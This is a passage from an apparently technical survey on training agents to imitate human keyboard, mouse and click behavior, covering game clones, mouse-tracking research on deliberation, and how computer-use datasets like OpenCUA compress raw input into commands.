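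The factored model loses information here that is closely related to intent. If the screen made it obvious that everyone would attack, each button's probability would be close to 0 or 1, and choosing the buttons independently would do no harm. But when two purposes are both plausible, the combination of buttons shows which one the player has. The recordings contain these combinations, but the factored output cannot represent how one button depends on another.

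The obvious solution is to list every combination, but 20 buttons and 121 possible mouse movements give about 127 million. VPT's designers reduced the list in two steps. First they used the fact that many buttons cancel out or exclude each other:

- forward or back, left or right, and sprint or sneak each leave 3 options (one, the other or neither), so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- the nine keys that choose an item to hold leave 10 options, counting none
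- jump, attack, use and drop can each be on or off, so 2⁴ = 16
- the inventory key excludes everything else, so it adds a single option

With the mouse movements included, this still gives over 500,000 combinations. The second step was to make the choice hierarchical. The network first picks a button combination and whether the mouse moves. A second output picks one of the 121 movements only if the mouse moves. The first output then has 27 × 10 × 16 × 2 + 1 = 8,641 classes. (Baker and colleagues print 8,461, but their formula gives 8,641.) The network can now learn that forward goes with attack, and that some button combinations go with a moving mouse. It still can't learn that a button combination goes with a movement in a particular direction, except where the screen predicts both.

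The change made less difference than the arithmetic would lead one to expect. Both versions collected and crafted items at fairly similar rates. The clearest difference was that the factored model chose far more null actions, although its training data contained none. This happens because a factored model treats each key as independent. If players always press exactly one of four keys, each a quarter of the time, the model leaves all four up with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%. Some of the idleness of VPT's early clones may therefore have come from the output layer rather than from how often people pause.

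Later systems have better solutions. At each tick, Pixels2Play makes eight choices in a row, each depending on the earlier ones: four for keys, two for mouse movement and two for mouse buttons. In the example, the model would pick forward half of the time and always add attack when it did, so it could reproduce the players' behavior exactly. To keep this fast enough for real-time play, a small second network makes the eight choices, and the large network runs only once per tick.

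A clone's actions can still be inconsistent from one tick to the next. It can charge at an enemy and then sample a retreat 50 milliseconds later. NitroGen generates 16 ticks of actions at once, and Magne and colleagues found that this made its actions more consistent over time than generating one tick at a time. In effect, this makes the action coarser, since each choice commits the clone to one course for a little longer.

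### Copying the last action

Giving a clone more information can make it act worse. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed this for several simulated control tasks and for driving. In their best-known example, a clone learns to drive from recordings in which a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after it brakes. This is called causal confusion because the clone relies on something that accompanies the person's action instead of on its cause.

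A clone of key presses can learn to repeat the previous action instead of responding to what is on the screen. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies this copying as the most common form of causal confusion. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that a copying clone has a low loss on both its training data and held-out recordings, so the problem isn't overfitting and ordinary checks don't detect it. In the held-out recordings, the previous action is always the person's own and is nearly always a good guide to the next one. Once the clone is in control, the previous action is its own, and it keeps repeating it. A self-driving car with this fault brakes late or not at all when a pedestrian comes into view.

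How often a clone can be right by copying the previous action depends on the action space. Someone who holds down the W key for one second produces 20 actions at 20 ticks a second, and 19 of them repeat the one before. At two ticks a second, the same key press produces two actions and one repeat. The higher tick rate records the moment of release more precisely, but it also adds many more examples that a clone can get right by copying.

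Hiding the previous actions from the model only partly solves the problem, because they are often visible on the screen. Minecraft, for instance, shows the player's arm swinging. NitroGen's training videos included a picture of the gamepad with the pressed buttons lit up, and Magne and colleagues used it to obtain their action labels. They covered the picture before training so that the clone couldn't use it as a shortcut.

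ByteDance's model, published in October 2025, takes a different approach. It started from a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text, and continued with more than 20,000 hours of recorded play as well as other material. In these recordings over 90% of actions repeat the previous one, although the share varies by game. *Game-TARS* leaves the repeats in the data and makes them count for less. The loss becomes

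minimize over θ:  Σ −ω_t log π_θ(a_t | H_t),  with ω_t = γ^(k_t − 1)

H_t is everything the model has seen and done up to moment t, and k_t is how many times in a row the current action has now occurred. The factor γ (gamma) is 1/2. A new action has k = 1 and a weight of 1, its first repeat has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. For a player who runs forward, jumps and keeps running, the weights are:

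| Tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys down | W | W | W | W | W + Space | W + Space | W |
| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Four of the seven actions are repeats, but they have only 31% of the total weight. The effect is much greater on a long pause, such as the refund worker's 80 null actions, which would have a combined weight of just under 2. Under the ordinary loss, predicting those null actions slightly better reduced the loss more than learning the whole refund decision did. With the new weights, learning the decision would reduce the loss about thirty times as much as that slight improvement would.

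The ByteDance team trained the model with and without the weights and compared the results:

| Measure | Ordinary loss | Repeats count for less |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on recorded play, all steps | 59% | 47% |
| Correct predictions, steps without repetition | 12% | 39% |
| Success in exploration and object tasks | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| Success in combat tasks | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success in crafting and menu tasks | 37.8% | 42.3% |

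The weighted model was worse at predicting people overall, but three times as good when it could not just repeat the previous key press. It also played better, though the difference in exploration is small enough to be noise. As in the grid-world experiments by Shah and colleagues, selecting a model by overall accuracy would pick the wrong one.

Because the weights depend on what the person did, a model that minimizes this loss perfectly no longer matches how often people take each action. Suppose people repeat their last action 90% of the time. After four identical actions in a row, another repeat has a weight of 1/16 and a change has a weight of 1. The best prediction for a repeat is then (0.9/16) / (0.9/16 + 0.1), or 36%. At this model's pace of 50 to 100 milliseconds per action, it would tend to release a key in well under half a second, even where people hold on, and it would cut pauses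 short in the same way. The weights therefore distort the distribution, as deleting null actions does, though less crudely. The success rates suggest that this distortion is worth accepting in games, but a clone that should hesitate when a particular person hesitates would need a different method.

*Game-TARS* handles deliberation separately, by having the model write short passages of reasoning before some of its actions. To decide where reasoning belongs in a recording, the team used an action-only version of the model to predict each of the player's moves. Where it was wrong, they assumed that a quick reaction was not enough. The model then proposed thoughts for those moments, and the team kept the ones that led it to the player's real action. The method is ingenious because it needs no record of the player's deliberation, but a wrong prediction is weak evidence that the player deliberated,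 since they may have reacted to a sound or picked one of two equally good routes without thinking.

In tests on Minecraft, the model's success rate was 55% without written reasoning, 63% with reasoning at selected moments, and 45% with reasoning at every step. In the number puzzle 2048, reasoning at every step more than doubled the score, while in the shooting game Doom the model did best with none. The amount of written reasoning that helps a clone therefore varies a lot from game to game, and the amount of thinking that helps the people it imitates probably does too.

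### Whether scale cures the copying

Weights and filters may be unnecessary if a large enough clone with enough data learns the right causes anyway. Yue and colleagues argue this with Pixels2Play. They recorded more than 8,300 hours of play in over 40 games, at 20 frames a second, and trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Their clone receives its past actions as input, which makes copying them possible, but it also learned from them to hold a key for several frames before switching, as players do. Without this input, it behaved less like a person.

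They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. A small network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on a moment ago, and three numbers that are pure noise. The training examples always brake for an obstacle and never otherwise. Because obstacles stay for several frames, the light and the braking usually go together. The measure of success is

c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle)

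which is large when the network brakes for obstacles and ignores the light. A purely linear network made no progress on it, although a linear rule would solve the problem. Every network with at least some nonlinearity got close to the right answer, and deeper ones got there faster.

Whenever an obstacle appears, one frame shows the obstacle without the light, and whenever it goes away, one frame shows the light without the obstacle. These rare frames distinguish the two explanations, and more training lets a network use them. Scale is therefore a plausible remedy when the other frames outweigh the evidence that the obstacle is the cause. If the light had been on exactly when an obstacle was present, no amount of training would have helped.

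A real game has no such clean test, so Yue and colleagues built an approximate one. They replaced about half of the video frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the record of past actions alone, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a model only copied its past actions, its predictions would hardly change. The measured change increased with the size of the model and the amount of data.

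The exception was the smallest amount of data, 30 million frames, where larger models did not reliably score higher. That is about 420 hours of play, or more than ten weeks of full-time work, so anyone hoping to clone a single person would probably start in the range where larger models haven't yet been shown to help. Copying was most pronounced with little data and when the output lacked the small network that makes the eight choices in turn.

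The score measures how much a model depends on the pictures, but not whether it depends on the right things in them. A clone that read the player's buttons off an uncovered on-screen gamepad would score very well. The score also kept rising in models that had begun to overfit, and at some points in training a model with 30 million frames outscored the same model with 500 million. There is good evidence that scale reduces the copying of past actions in this family of models, but the broader claim in the title, that scale improves causal reasoning, rests mainly on the toy problem.

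Some errors seem to remain at any scale. Yue and colleagues fitted a curve to the largest model's errors in predicting the keyboard. In that fit, each doubling of the data removed only about 15% of the distance to a floor above zero error. Some of the remaining error may come from reasons the players never expressed. Some is probably due to the model's limited input, since it receives images of 192 by 192 pixels and its context covers only the last 200 ticks, or ten seconds. If a player turns left because of something she saw a minute ago, the model lacks the information that would explain the turn.

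In one test in the shooter Quake, the player has to press three red buttons in a maze to open a door, and the clone often missed some of them. Walking past a button differs from pressing it in only a few frames, so the difference barely affects the training loss, even though it decides whether the door opens. With the instruction "press the red button", all four sizes of the model succeeded substantially more often, although there were only five attempts per condition. The clone could evidently already press buttons but lacked the information that pressing them mattered here. It can follow only simple instructions like those in its training data, which another model generated from the recordings as guesses at what the player might have been told to do.

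### Game clones in 2026

Some recent clones play many games. NitroGen learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, and it can fight, navigate and jump between platforms in several of them without extra training. Its actions are gamepad buttons and stick positions, which are about as detailed as key presses. It sees one frame at a time. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving it more past frames, which they attribute to action games, where the current frame usually shows what to do. But they had chosen test tasks in which the first frame provides enough context, so the result is weak evidence about games that require memory. They describe the model as a system that reacts quickly but cannot plan far ahead or follow instructions.

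In *GameWAM* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict upcoming video as well as upcoming key presses and mouse movements, hoping it would learn what actions do. The model plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first part, then replans from a new observation. In Minecraft, it was competitive with other agents and needed fewer actions. The team also took more of its training clips from around events such as mining a block, reasoning that much of the footage between them is walking and incidental looking around. That is sensible for learning to mine, but a player who is looking around may be deciding where to go.

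The model produces each plan by starting from random numbers and gradually refining them into actions. When the researchers reused the same random numbers at every replanning, the player sometimes kept turning on the spot because slow variations in those numbers were steering the camera. An onlooker could easily mistake this for searching, which is a good reason not to infer a clone's purpose from how it moves.

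The most informative comparison of cloning with what can follow it comes from Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, published in October 2026. They took two general models and trained them to imitate 6,044 recordings of play, some of them from the VPT and Pixels2Play collections. Then they used reinforcement learning in sixteen small games of their own making, with a score as the reward. None of these was Minecraft. On 300 Minecraft tasks the success rates were:

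| Model | Before cloning | After cloning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 9.2% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 35 billion parameters | 7.8% | 23.4% | about 41% |

Cloning barely improved the smaller model, but the larger one learned a good deal from the same recordings, which gives some support to the argument from scale. But practice with a score helped the smaller model far more than imitation had, and nearly closed the gap between the two models. The number of tasks the smaller model completed in at least half of its attempts rose from 20 to 136.

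In the same test, NitroGen succeeded in 0.00% of attempts and Pixels2Play in 0.29%. These figures understate the clones' ability to play, because the tasks come as written instructions, which NitroGen cannot read and Pixels2Play can follow only in simple cases. The test measures whether a clone does what it is asked, so a model that had copied human play perfectly but did not know the task might also fail most attempts.

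Player-1's action space lets the model hold a key for a whole step and combine several inputs, such as holding W while tapping Space for a running jump. During cloning, Ouyang and colleagues showed the model rarer inputs and combinations more often so that common ones would not dominate. The model began to use combinations more during reinforcement learning, without further human examples. The recordings already included combined key presses, but the score gave the model an incentive to use them.

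## Mouse movement as an action

A key is either up or down, but a mouse can move almost any distance in any direction between frames. A mouse trace records that movement as a list of pointer positions with their times, or of the displacements from each position to the next. In the refund, the trace covers the half second in which the worker moves the pointer to Send, and the click coordinate, (912, 640), is its last point. Very different traces can end in the same click, so a trace may hold information about the worker that the coordinate doesn't.

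### Positions, displacements and bins

An absolute coordinate specifies a place on the screen, while a relative one specifies an offset from the pointer's current position. Ouyang and colleagues let Player-1 use both. Its absolute coordinates are pairs of numbers from 0 to 1,000, and its relative coordinates are pairs from −1,000 to 1,000, scaled to the screen's width and height. Absolute coordinates work well for clicking a visible button. In many games, though, there is no pointer and the mouse turns the player's view, so an action can only specify how far the mouse moves. VPT uses relative movements throughout, which turn the view during play and move the cursor when a menu is open.

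A 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen allows about 8.3 million possible displacements per frame, most of which would never occur in the training data. A network that instead outputs a single number per axis goes wrong when people do different things. If half of the workers head for Send on the right and half for Cancel on the left, the guess with the smallest average squared error is a movement between the two buttons, which no worker makes.

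Binning solves both problems. The designer divides the displacements along each axis into a few ranges, and the network gives each range a probability, so left and right can both be likely. Baker and colleagues gave VPT 11 bins per axis, which make its 121 mouse movements. FDM-1, a model Standard Intelligence published in February 2026, has 49 per axis, or 2,401 movements. In both systems the bins are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. VPT needs small, exact movements to drag an item to the correct slot of a Minecraft crafting menu, but not to look around a landscape, and in early tests the uneven bins improved its crafting. The width of FDM-1's bins grows exponentially with the size of the movement, because small movements are much more frequent than large ones.

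To turn a bin back into a movement, VPT uses the center of the bin, so all movements in one bin become the same movement. As an illustration (neither system uses exactly these bins), suppose that one bin stands for no movement and that the centers on each side of it grow by a constant factor from 1 pixel to 1,920. With 49 bins, the factor is about 1.39, and the centers on either side of 150 pixels are 138 and 192. A movement of 150 pixels therefore becomes 138, an error of 12. With 11 bins, the factor is about 6.6 and the nearest center is 44, an error of 106. Here is the same calculation for a pointer that slows down over four frames as it nears a button:

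| Recorded movement | After rounding, 49 bins | After rounding, 11 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 150 pixels | 138 | 44 |
| 60 pixels | 52 | 44 |
| 10 pixels | 10 | 7 |
| 2 pixels | 2 | 1 |

The recorded pointer travels 222 pixels. The rounded one travels 202 with 49 bins and about 95 with 11. (VPT's real bins had to cover shorter distances, since its game window was 640 by 360 pixels.) When the clone is running, it can still reach the button, because the next frame shows that the pointer has stopped short and the clone can add a small movement, where the bins are narrow.

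Rounding therefore does little harm to the clone's aim, but it can remove small details of the path. In the version with 49 bins, a pointer that moves 60 pixels up and drifts 3 pixels to the side keeps its drift, because each axis is binned separately and the bins are narrower for small movements. On a diagonal path, the same drift might change a sideways movement from 60 pixels to 57. Both fall into the same bin, so the drift disappears. It could be recovered for VPT's contractors, because their recorder stored the unrounded movements.

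### Predicting the next click

A mouse that moves 40 pixels to the right could be heading for any button on that side of the screen. During training, FDM-1 therefore predicts the position of the next click along with every mouse movement. According to Standard Intelligence, this helps it produce accurate trajectories.

The next click reveals part of the person's intent, because it is the purpose of the movement. Training the model to predict it adds no information to the recording, which already contains the click a few frames later. But a one-second movement then supplies 30 examples that train the model to predict where the pointer is going. Without this extra task, other parts of the training signal could easily outweigh the destination.

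However, the label is based on the click that eventually followed, so it can misstate what the worker intended earlier in the movement. Suppose a worker moves toward Cancel, changes his mind halfway and clicks Send. Every frame is labeled Send, even those where he was still heading for Cancel, although the displacements still record the detour.

### Whether the path shows deliberation

Psychologists have studied such detours for about twenty years. In *Continuous attraction toward phonological competitors*, Spivey, Grosjean and Knoblich (2005) showed 42 students two pictures in the upper corners of a screen. Half a second later, a voice named one of the pictures and the student clicked it. Sometimes the two names began alike, as with candle and candy, and sometimes they didn't, as with candle and jacket. The delay was meant to get students moving upward before they heard the word. Most did,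 so they had to choose in mid-movement. Software logged the pointer's position about 36 times a second.

| Measure | Similar names | Different names |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the wrong picture | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| Duration of the movement | 1,477 ms | 1,360 ms |
| Length of the path | 30.4 cm | 26.7 cm |
| Share of the movement before the pointer was reliably closer to the right picture | 76% | 43% |

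All rows except the first exclude trials with a wrong click. Even when the student chose correctly, the pointer bent on average toward the rejected picture. Spivey and colleagues concluded that both words were partly active in the listener's mind and influenced the hand's movement at the same time. A mixture of straight trips and trips that first went to the wrong picture would also average out to a gentle curve, so they measured how far each path bent. The bends formed one cluster, with a standard index of bimodality of 0.38, well below the usual cutoff of 0.555 for two groups.

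van der Wel, Eder and colleagues (2009), in *Trajectories emerging from discrete versus continuous processing models in phonological competitor tasks*, objected that a smooth curve doesn't require a half-made decision. A person may start moving upward, make up their mind all at once, and begin a second movement before finishing the first. The hand then blends the two. A simulation built this way reproduced the 2005 results.

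Spivey, Dale and colleagues (2010), in *Do Curved Reaching Movements Emerge From Competing Perceptions?*, answered with another team's experiment in which the correct picture was directly above the starting point. The rival model predicts no curve in this case, because both of its movements would go straight up, yet the paths still bent toward the picture with the similar name. They also conceded that when experimenters changed the target after the pointer had started to move, about 90% of the paths had a sharp corner, which does look like one command followed by another.

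Later studies found these corners without any such trick. *Movement tracking of psychological processes* (Wulff, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) used data from 60 people who sorted 19 animals into classes, for instance deciding whether a whale is a fish or a mammal. Among correct answers, 68% of paths for typical animals were straight, compared with 52% for atypical ones like the whale. Another 9% of paths for typical animals and 25% for atypical ones went over to the wrong answer before turning sharply back. The average path for atypical animals lies between these two types, and few people moved that way.

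Accounting for the averaging problem has already changed some conclusions. Tonn, Schaaf and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling decision errors from action execution in mouse-tracking studies*, reanalyzed 12 published experiments, including their own. People moved the pointer to a target on the left or right, which made something appear either above that target or on the opposite side. Paths curved more when it appeared on the opposite side, and researchers had taken this as a sign that the expected event steered the hand. But in one typical experiment, people first moved the wrong way in 17.5% of the opposite-side trials, compared with 9.8% of the others. When Tonn and colleagues removed these false starts, the difference in curvature vanished. People still took longer to start moving in the opposite-side trials (706 milliseconds against 634), so the delay before the movement was better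 evidence than the shape of the path.

Researchers disagree about what a slight bend in the mouse's path means. Fischer and Hartmann (2014), in *Pushing forward in embodied cognition*, argue that a path that never crosses to the wrong side may simply reflect a later decision. *Extending the reach of mousetracking in numerical cognition*, a reply, argues that more difficulty and more competition between the options are essentially the same thing. This disagreement matters less for cloning than for psychology, because under either reading the bend suggests that the person hadn't finished deciding when their hand started moving.

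The pointer also doesn't move exactly as the hand does. Many operating systems speed up the pointer when the hand moves fast, and Fischer and Hartmann advise experimenters to turn this off. Wulff and colleagues report that slower pointer settings produce fewer abrupt changes of mind, although the difference between experimental conditions stays about the same size. If a clone's training data come from many people's own computers, the difference between a sharp corner in one trace and a gentle curve in another may partly reflect the computers' pointer settings.

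The office also differs from the laboratory in when people move. *Using mouse cursor tracking to investigate online cognition* (2020), a review of such experiments, notes that the effect varies with the starting procedure and was largest when people had to start moving by a deadline. The refund worker has no such deadline. If he decides with the mouse at rest and then goes straight to Send, the path contains no information about his deliberation, though the pause before it may contain a good deal.

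Still, mouse traces seem to be informative outside these tightly controlled tasks. In 24% of trials in *Making decisions about health information on social media*, the pointer had almost reached one answer when the person abruptly turned to the other. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded people reading and comparing answers from language models. Their mouse movements carried information about which answer they preferred that wasn't in the text or their gaze, and adding it made models of their preferences much more accurate. Much of this information came from scrolling through long answers, so the result may not extend to a short refund request that fits on one screen.

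It isn't obvious which features of a mouse trace matter. In *Exploring the synthesis of mouse cursor tracking and drift diffusion modeling*, Grenke, Scherbaum and Schoemann (2025) had 103 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. They fitted a drift diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and tried to predict its parameters from 18 measures of the pointer's movement. Only four contributed significantly.

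### Agents that drag and draw

For most computer-use agents, a drag consists of a start and an end point, which can't describe a signature or a circular motion. Hu, Lin and Shou (2025), in *ShowUI-π*, built a small model that outputs the path itself. Every action is a list of triples (x, y, m), where x and y give the pointer's position and m states whether the mouse button is down or up. A click is then a drag that goes nowhere:

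click: (x₁, y₁, down), (x₁, y₁, up)

drag: (x₁, y₁, down), (x₂, y₂, down), …, (x_T, y_T, up)

The model needs no bins. Like GameWAM, it refines random numbers into an action, here by flow matching, in which the network learns which way to move the numbers at each stage. In its simplest form, the training objective is:

minimize over θ:  average of ‖v_θ(â, s | o, Q) − u‖²

Here â is the half-finished action at stage s, o is the current screen, and Q is the instruction. v_θ is the velocity the network proposes, and u is the velocity that would lead to the recorded action. Different random starts can lead to different actions, so the model can go left on one attempt and right on another instead of averaging the two.

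Hu and colleagues trained three versions of the model on the same 20,000 drags. The version that wrote its coordinates as text came close to the recorded points in 0.4% of cases, compared with 47% for the version that used diffusion and 79% for the one that used flow matching, a related method. Giving the first and last points of each drag ten times the weight of the others raised the share of completed tasks from 10% to 27%. That makes sense, because the purpose of a drag is usually to move a particular item to a particular place.

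On the full set of 505 drag tasks, the model did slightly better overall than much larger agents, but the breakdown is more interesting than the total:

| Agent | Dragging files | PowerPoint | Handwriting | All five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-π, continuous path | 13% | 23% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5, commands | 86% | 21% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenCUA-7B, commands | 99% | 5% | 0% | 22% |

A file only has to arrive in the right folder, and for this a start and an end point are enough. Handwriting consists of nothing but the path, and there the commands fail. (The comparison is somewhat uneven. The other agents had at most three steps per task, and Gemini failed at handwriting because it kept calling the wrong tool.)

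ShowUI-π is still not a clone of how people move. Some of its training drags came from people, but others came from scripts that a language model wrote, and those lack human hesitation. The test also accepts an action only if it lies close to the recorded path, so a person who took a different but equally good route would fail.

### How agents' traces differ from people's

Ordinary browsing agents leave hardly any mouse trace. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven of these agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a purpose-built website. The students' pointers moved continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target, with a single movement event followed at once by the button press and release. A classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse behavior distinguished the agents from the students and from one another almost without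 error. It did considerably worse on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training, so its near-perfect score partly reflects the tasks it was trained on.

Three measures in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) make the contrast precise. Movement efficiency is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the length of the path:

η = ‖p_N − p_0‖ / Σ ‖p_i − p_(i−1)‖

where p_0 to p_N are the recorded positions. A single jump has an efficiency of exactly 1, while people's corrections and detours lower it. In the 2005 experiment, for example, paths were 14% longer when the names sounded alike, which would reduce the efficiency by about 12%. The second measure, trajectory entropy, sorts the directions of movement into 20 ranges and is higher the more evenly the movement spreads over them. The third counts jumps of more than 100 pixels.

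Agents also differ from one another. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that most relied more on the keyboard than the mouse, and that the length of their mouse paths depended on how they perceived a page. Skyvern, which works from a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, had the shortest paths. These differences therefore mainly reflect how engineers built the agents. An agent whose only pointer action is a click at a coordinate can't express doubt through mouse movement, so a jump to a button doesn't show that it had no doubts.

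### A long hover over Cancel

Suppose two workers approve the same refund and click Send at the same moment. Before clicking, one leaves the pointer in the answer box for three seconds, while the other moves it to Cancel and leaves it there for three seconds. Their click logs are identical, so a clone trained on clicks can't learn any difference between them.

A clone trained on 30 displacements a second receives the second worker's movement to Cancel, about 90 null actions during the pause there, and the movement to Send, along with frames that show the pointer's position. Deleting the null actions removes the three-second pause but keeps the detour. If the model also predicts the next click, the correct prediction is Send throughout, even while the pointer is on Cancel.

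Hovers are easy to overinterpret. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) counts a hover whenever the pointer stays still for more than half a second, treats it as a moment of "hesitation or focused inspection", and uses total hover time as its indicator of prolonged deliberation. The two workers hovered for the same length of time and differed only in where, so by that measure they deliberated equally long. The second worker may have been about to cancel, or he may have moved the pointer out of the way to read the message.

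How much the pointer's resting place reveals depends on his habits. Suppose he seriously considers canceling 10% of such requests, and his pointer rests on Cancel in 40% of those cases and 5% of the others. In 1,000 requests, he would hover over Cancel 40 times when he was considering it and 45 times when he wasn't. A hover would therefore raise the probability that he considered canceling from 10% to 47%, which is still slightly less than even odds.

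To estimate these habits, the shop could check whether he cancels more often on requests similar to those that make him hover. If he does, the hovers probably reflect indecision, and a clone that reproduces them on the right requests has learned something about when he hesitates. If he doesn't, the clone may have learned only where he tends to rest his mouse.

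## Clicks and typed strings in computer-use agents

The two workers who hovered in different places before approving the refund both end with the same interface command, click(912, 640), which stands for many input events. Most agents that operate desktop software act at this level. The model receives a screenshot, writes a command, and receives a new screenshot after other software carries out the command.

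OpenCUA, by Wang and colleagues, is an unusually well-documented attempt to train such an agent on recordings of people. Most of the agent's commands come from PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard. The team added a few that only an agent needs, such as terminate('success') to declare the task finished.

### From a raw log to a list of commands

Suppose a support worker copies an order number, scrolls down and types a note. Here is what OpenCUA's rules would do to an invented log of this:

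| Raw events | Rule | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 31 pointer positions; left button down, up, down, up | Keep the end of the movement and join two quick clicks | doubleClick(412, 300) |
| Ctrl down, C down, C up, Ctrl up | Treat a modifier key plus another key as a shortcut | hotkey(ctrl, c) |
| 6 turns of the mouse wheel | Add up turns in the same direction | scroll(0, −6) |
| 22 pointer positions; left button down, up | Keep the end of the movement | click(640, 712) |
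| 16 key events for eight letters | Join consecutive letters | write("refunded") |

The 85 events become five commands, and the software adds terminate at the end.

Each command also needs a screenshot. OpenCUA's software finds the moment when the mouse started moving toward the click, then searches backward from there for the last frame that looks different. A frame from the moment of the click would show the pointer already on the button. A clone could then learn to click wherever the pointer is, which is useless once it has to choose the place itself. In the refund, the mouse starts moving at 5.10 seconds and the click comes at 5.66, so the clone gets a frame from before 5.10, with "yes" in the answer box and the pointer not yet moving toward Send.

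This solves the problem of the leaked answer, but the picture leaves out any warning or tooltip that appears while the pointer is moving, even if that is why the person clicked.

The dataset has 22,625 tasks, about 12,000 of them on Windows and 5,000 each on macOS and Ubuntu, and covers more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Part-time annotators took six months to record the tasks. The dataset cost about $32,000, including the model-written reasoning text for each step. Clicks make up 57% to 64% of the commands, depending on the operating system, and typed strings make up 8% to 10%.

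### What the merging discards

Corrections can disappear as well as pauses, either when a recorder applies the backspaces or when the annotator reviews the list of actions. XLANG Lab's *Annotation Pipeline*, the instructions for people who record tasks for OpenCUA, asks them to avoid unnecessary actions, then to delete any action that the task can be completed without. In the refund example, the annotator would have to delete the abandoned "no" and both backspaces, since the worker could have typed "yes" straight away.

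Finally, a model checks the remaining steps, and training skips those it judges wrong or redundant. The reasoning text for later steps can still mention the mistake, so the clone gets some examples of how to correct an error without being trained to make it. Wang and colleagues want such examples, and they stopped requiring flawless demonstrations because those limit a model's ability to recover from its own errors. The instruction to delete unnecessary actions works against this aim.

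These agents are weak at recovering from mistakes. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) points out that the standard formulation of a computer-use task does not specify what an agent should do once early mistakes have made the task impossible to complete from its current state. Wang and colleagues found that when a wrong action had no visible effect, their agent might repeat it, often indefinitely. A shortage of recorded corrections may be part of the reason, although they did not test this.

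Abandoned menus are a harder case, because opening one isn't necessarily a mistake. A worker may open the list of refund reasons, see that none of them fits, and close it. What he learned affects his answer, but he could have completed the task without those two clicks, so the annotator should delete them. Because the rule keeps only what was necessary for the result, it removes most of a person's visible deliberation.

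OpenCUA may preserve some hovering. It has a moveTo(x, y) command, which accounts for 5% to 9% of actions, so a pointer that came to rest on Cancel could be recorded as a moveTo with Cancel's coordinates. But the command has no duration, so three seconds of hesitation over the button would look the same as a brief stop on the way to somewhere else.

The clone also loses information from the screen, such as a message that appears for two seconds and vanishes between two screenshots. OpenCUA's model receives three screenshots at a time. In the team's tests, three worked much better than one, while five gave little further improvement and used 3,000 more tokens (the units in which a model processes text and images). Adding screenshots from earlier steps doesn't help if none of them captured the message.

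OpenCUA discards all of this information after recording it, since its recorder saves the screen video and the timed mouse and keyboard events. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used such raw logs to train a model that finds actions in tutorial videos and gives their start and end times, such as typing from 3.5 to 5.5 seconds. *VideoAgentTrek* used these times to cut up the video, but it too left them out of the agent's training records, which consisted of a screenshot, a short written thought, the type of action and its content.

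### Why agents use commands anyway

One reason to use screenshots instead of video is that video takes far more tokens. Standard Intelligence estimates that an ordinary vision-language model needs a million tokens for one minute of screen video at 30 frames a second. That minute contains 1,800 frames, while an average OpenCUA task needs fewer than 20 screenshots.

Having fewer steps also changes how much each one counts in the training loss. The list of commands for the refund has only four examples, and write("yes") is one of them. Merging the steps discards the pause, but it also keeps the moments when the worker does nothing from outweighing the decision. A clone trained on the commands may therefore learn more about what the worker wanted than one trained on the key presses, even though its data contain less information.

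Commands also suit language models. A command is a short line of text, so a model can write it without a new output layer, and the model has already learned from its earlier training roughly what "click" and "write" mean. VPT, by contrast, needed a specially constructed set of thousands of button combinations for its network to choose from.

Commands are also easy to grade. Wang and colleagues built AgentNetBench from 100 of their recorded tasks. A click counts as correct if it lands inside a box around the target. Typed text is scored by how many edits would turn it into the reference text, and a keyboard shortcut has to match exactly. The test accepts several actions at many steps, since people can, for example, reopen a closed browser tab with Ctrl+Shift+T or through the history menu. OpenCUA's 32-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 79.1% of steps, and the ranking of models on this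 test generally agreed with their ranking on live tasks. Mouse paths are much harder to grade, and ShowUI-π's test rejected routes that were different but equally good. But AgentNetBench doesn't measure what the merging removed, so a clone that clicks Send instantly gets full marks even if the person hesitated for a long time first.

Wang and colleagues' ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time, varied the number of screenshots, the amount of data and the reasoning text. They didn't vary the merging rules, so there is no direct measurement of how those rules affect performance. One result suggests that a model learns little from commands alone. Training on about 27,000 recordings of screenshots and commands produced a success rate of only 4.4% on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop software. With model-written reasoning before each action, and some other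 changes to the training recipe, about the same number of recordings produced a rate of 18.5%.

### Calls to code and application interfaces

An agent can also act without using the screen, for example by calling `approve_refund(order=5127)` through an application interface (a set of functions that one program offers to others) or by renaming 300 files with a line of shell code. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can click, type and drag, and can also run shell commands to inspect files and execute scripts.

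These calls are often faster than clicking, but the refund worker never made one and may not have access to the function. People do write scripts, and OpenCUA would record a line typed into a terminal as a write command. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not know the most effective way to do a task, such as using shortcuts or code. So for most office work, a clone that acts through calls has no human calls to copy.

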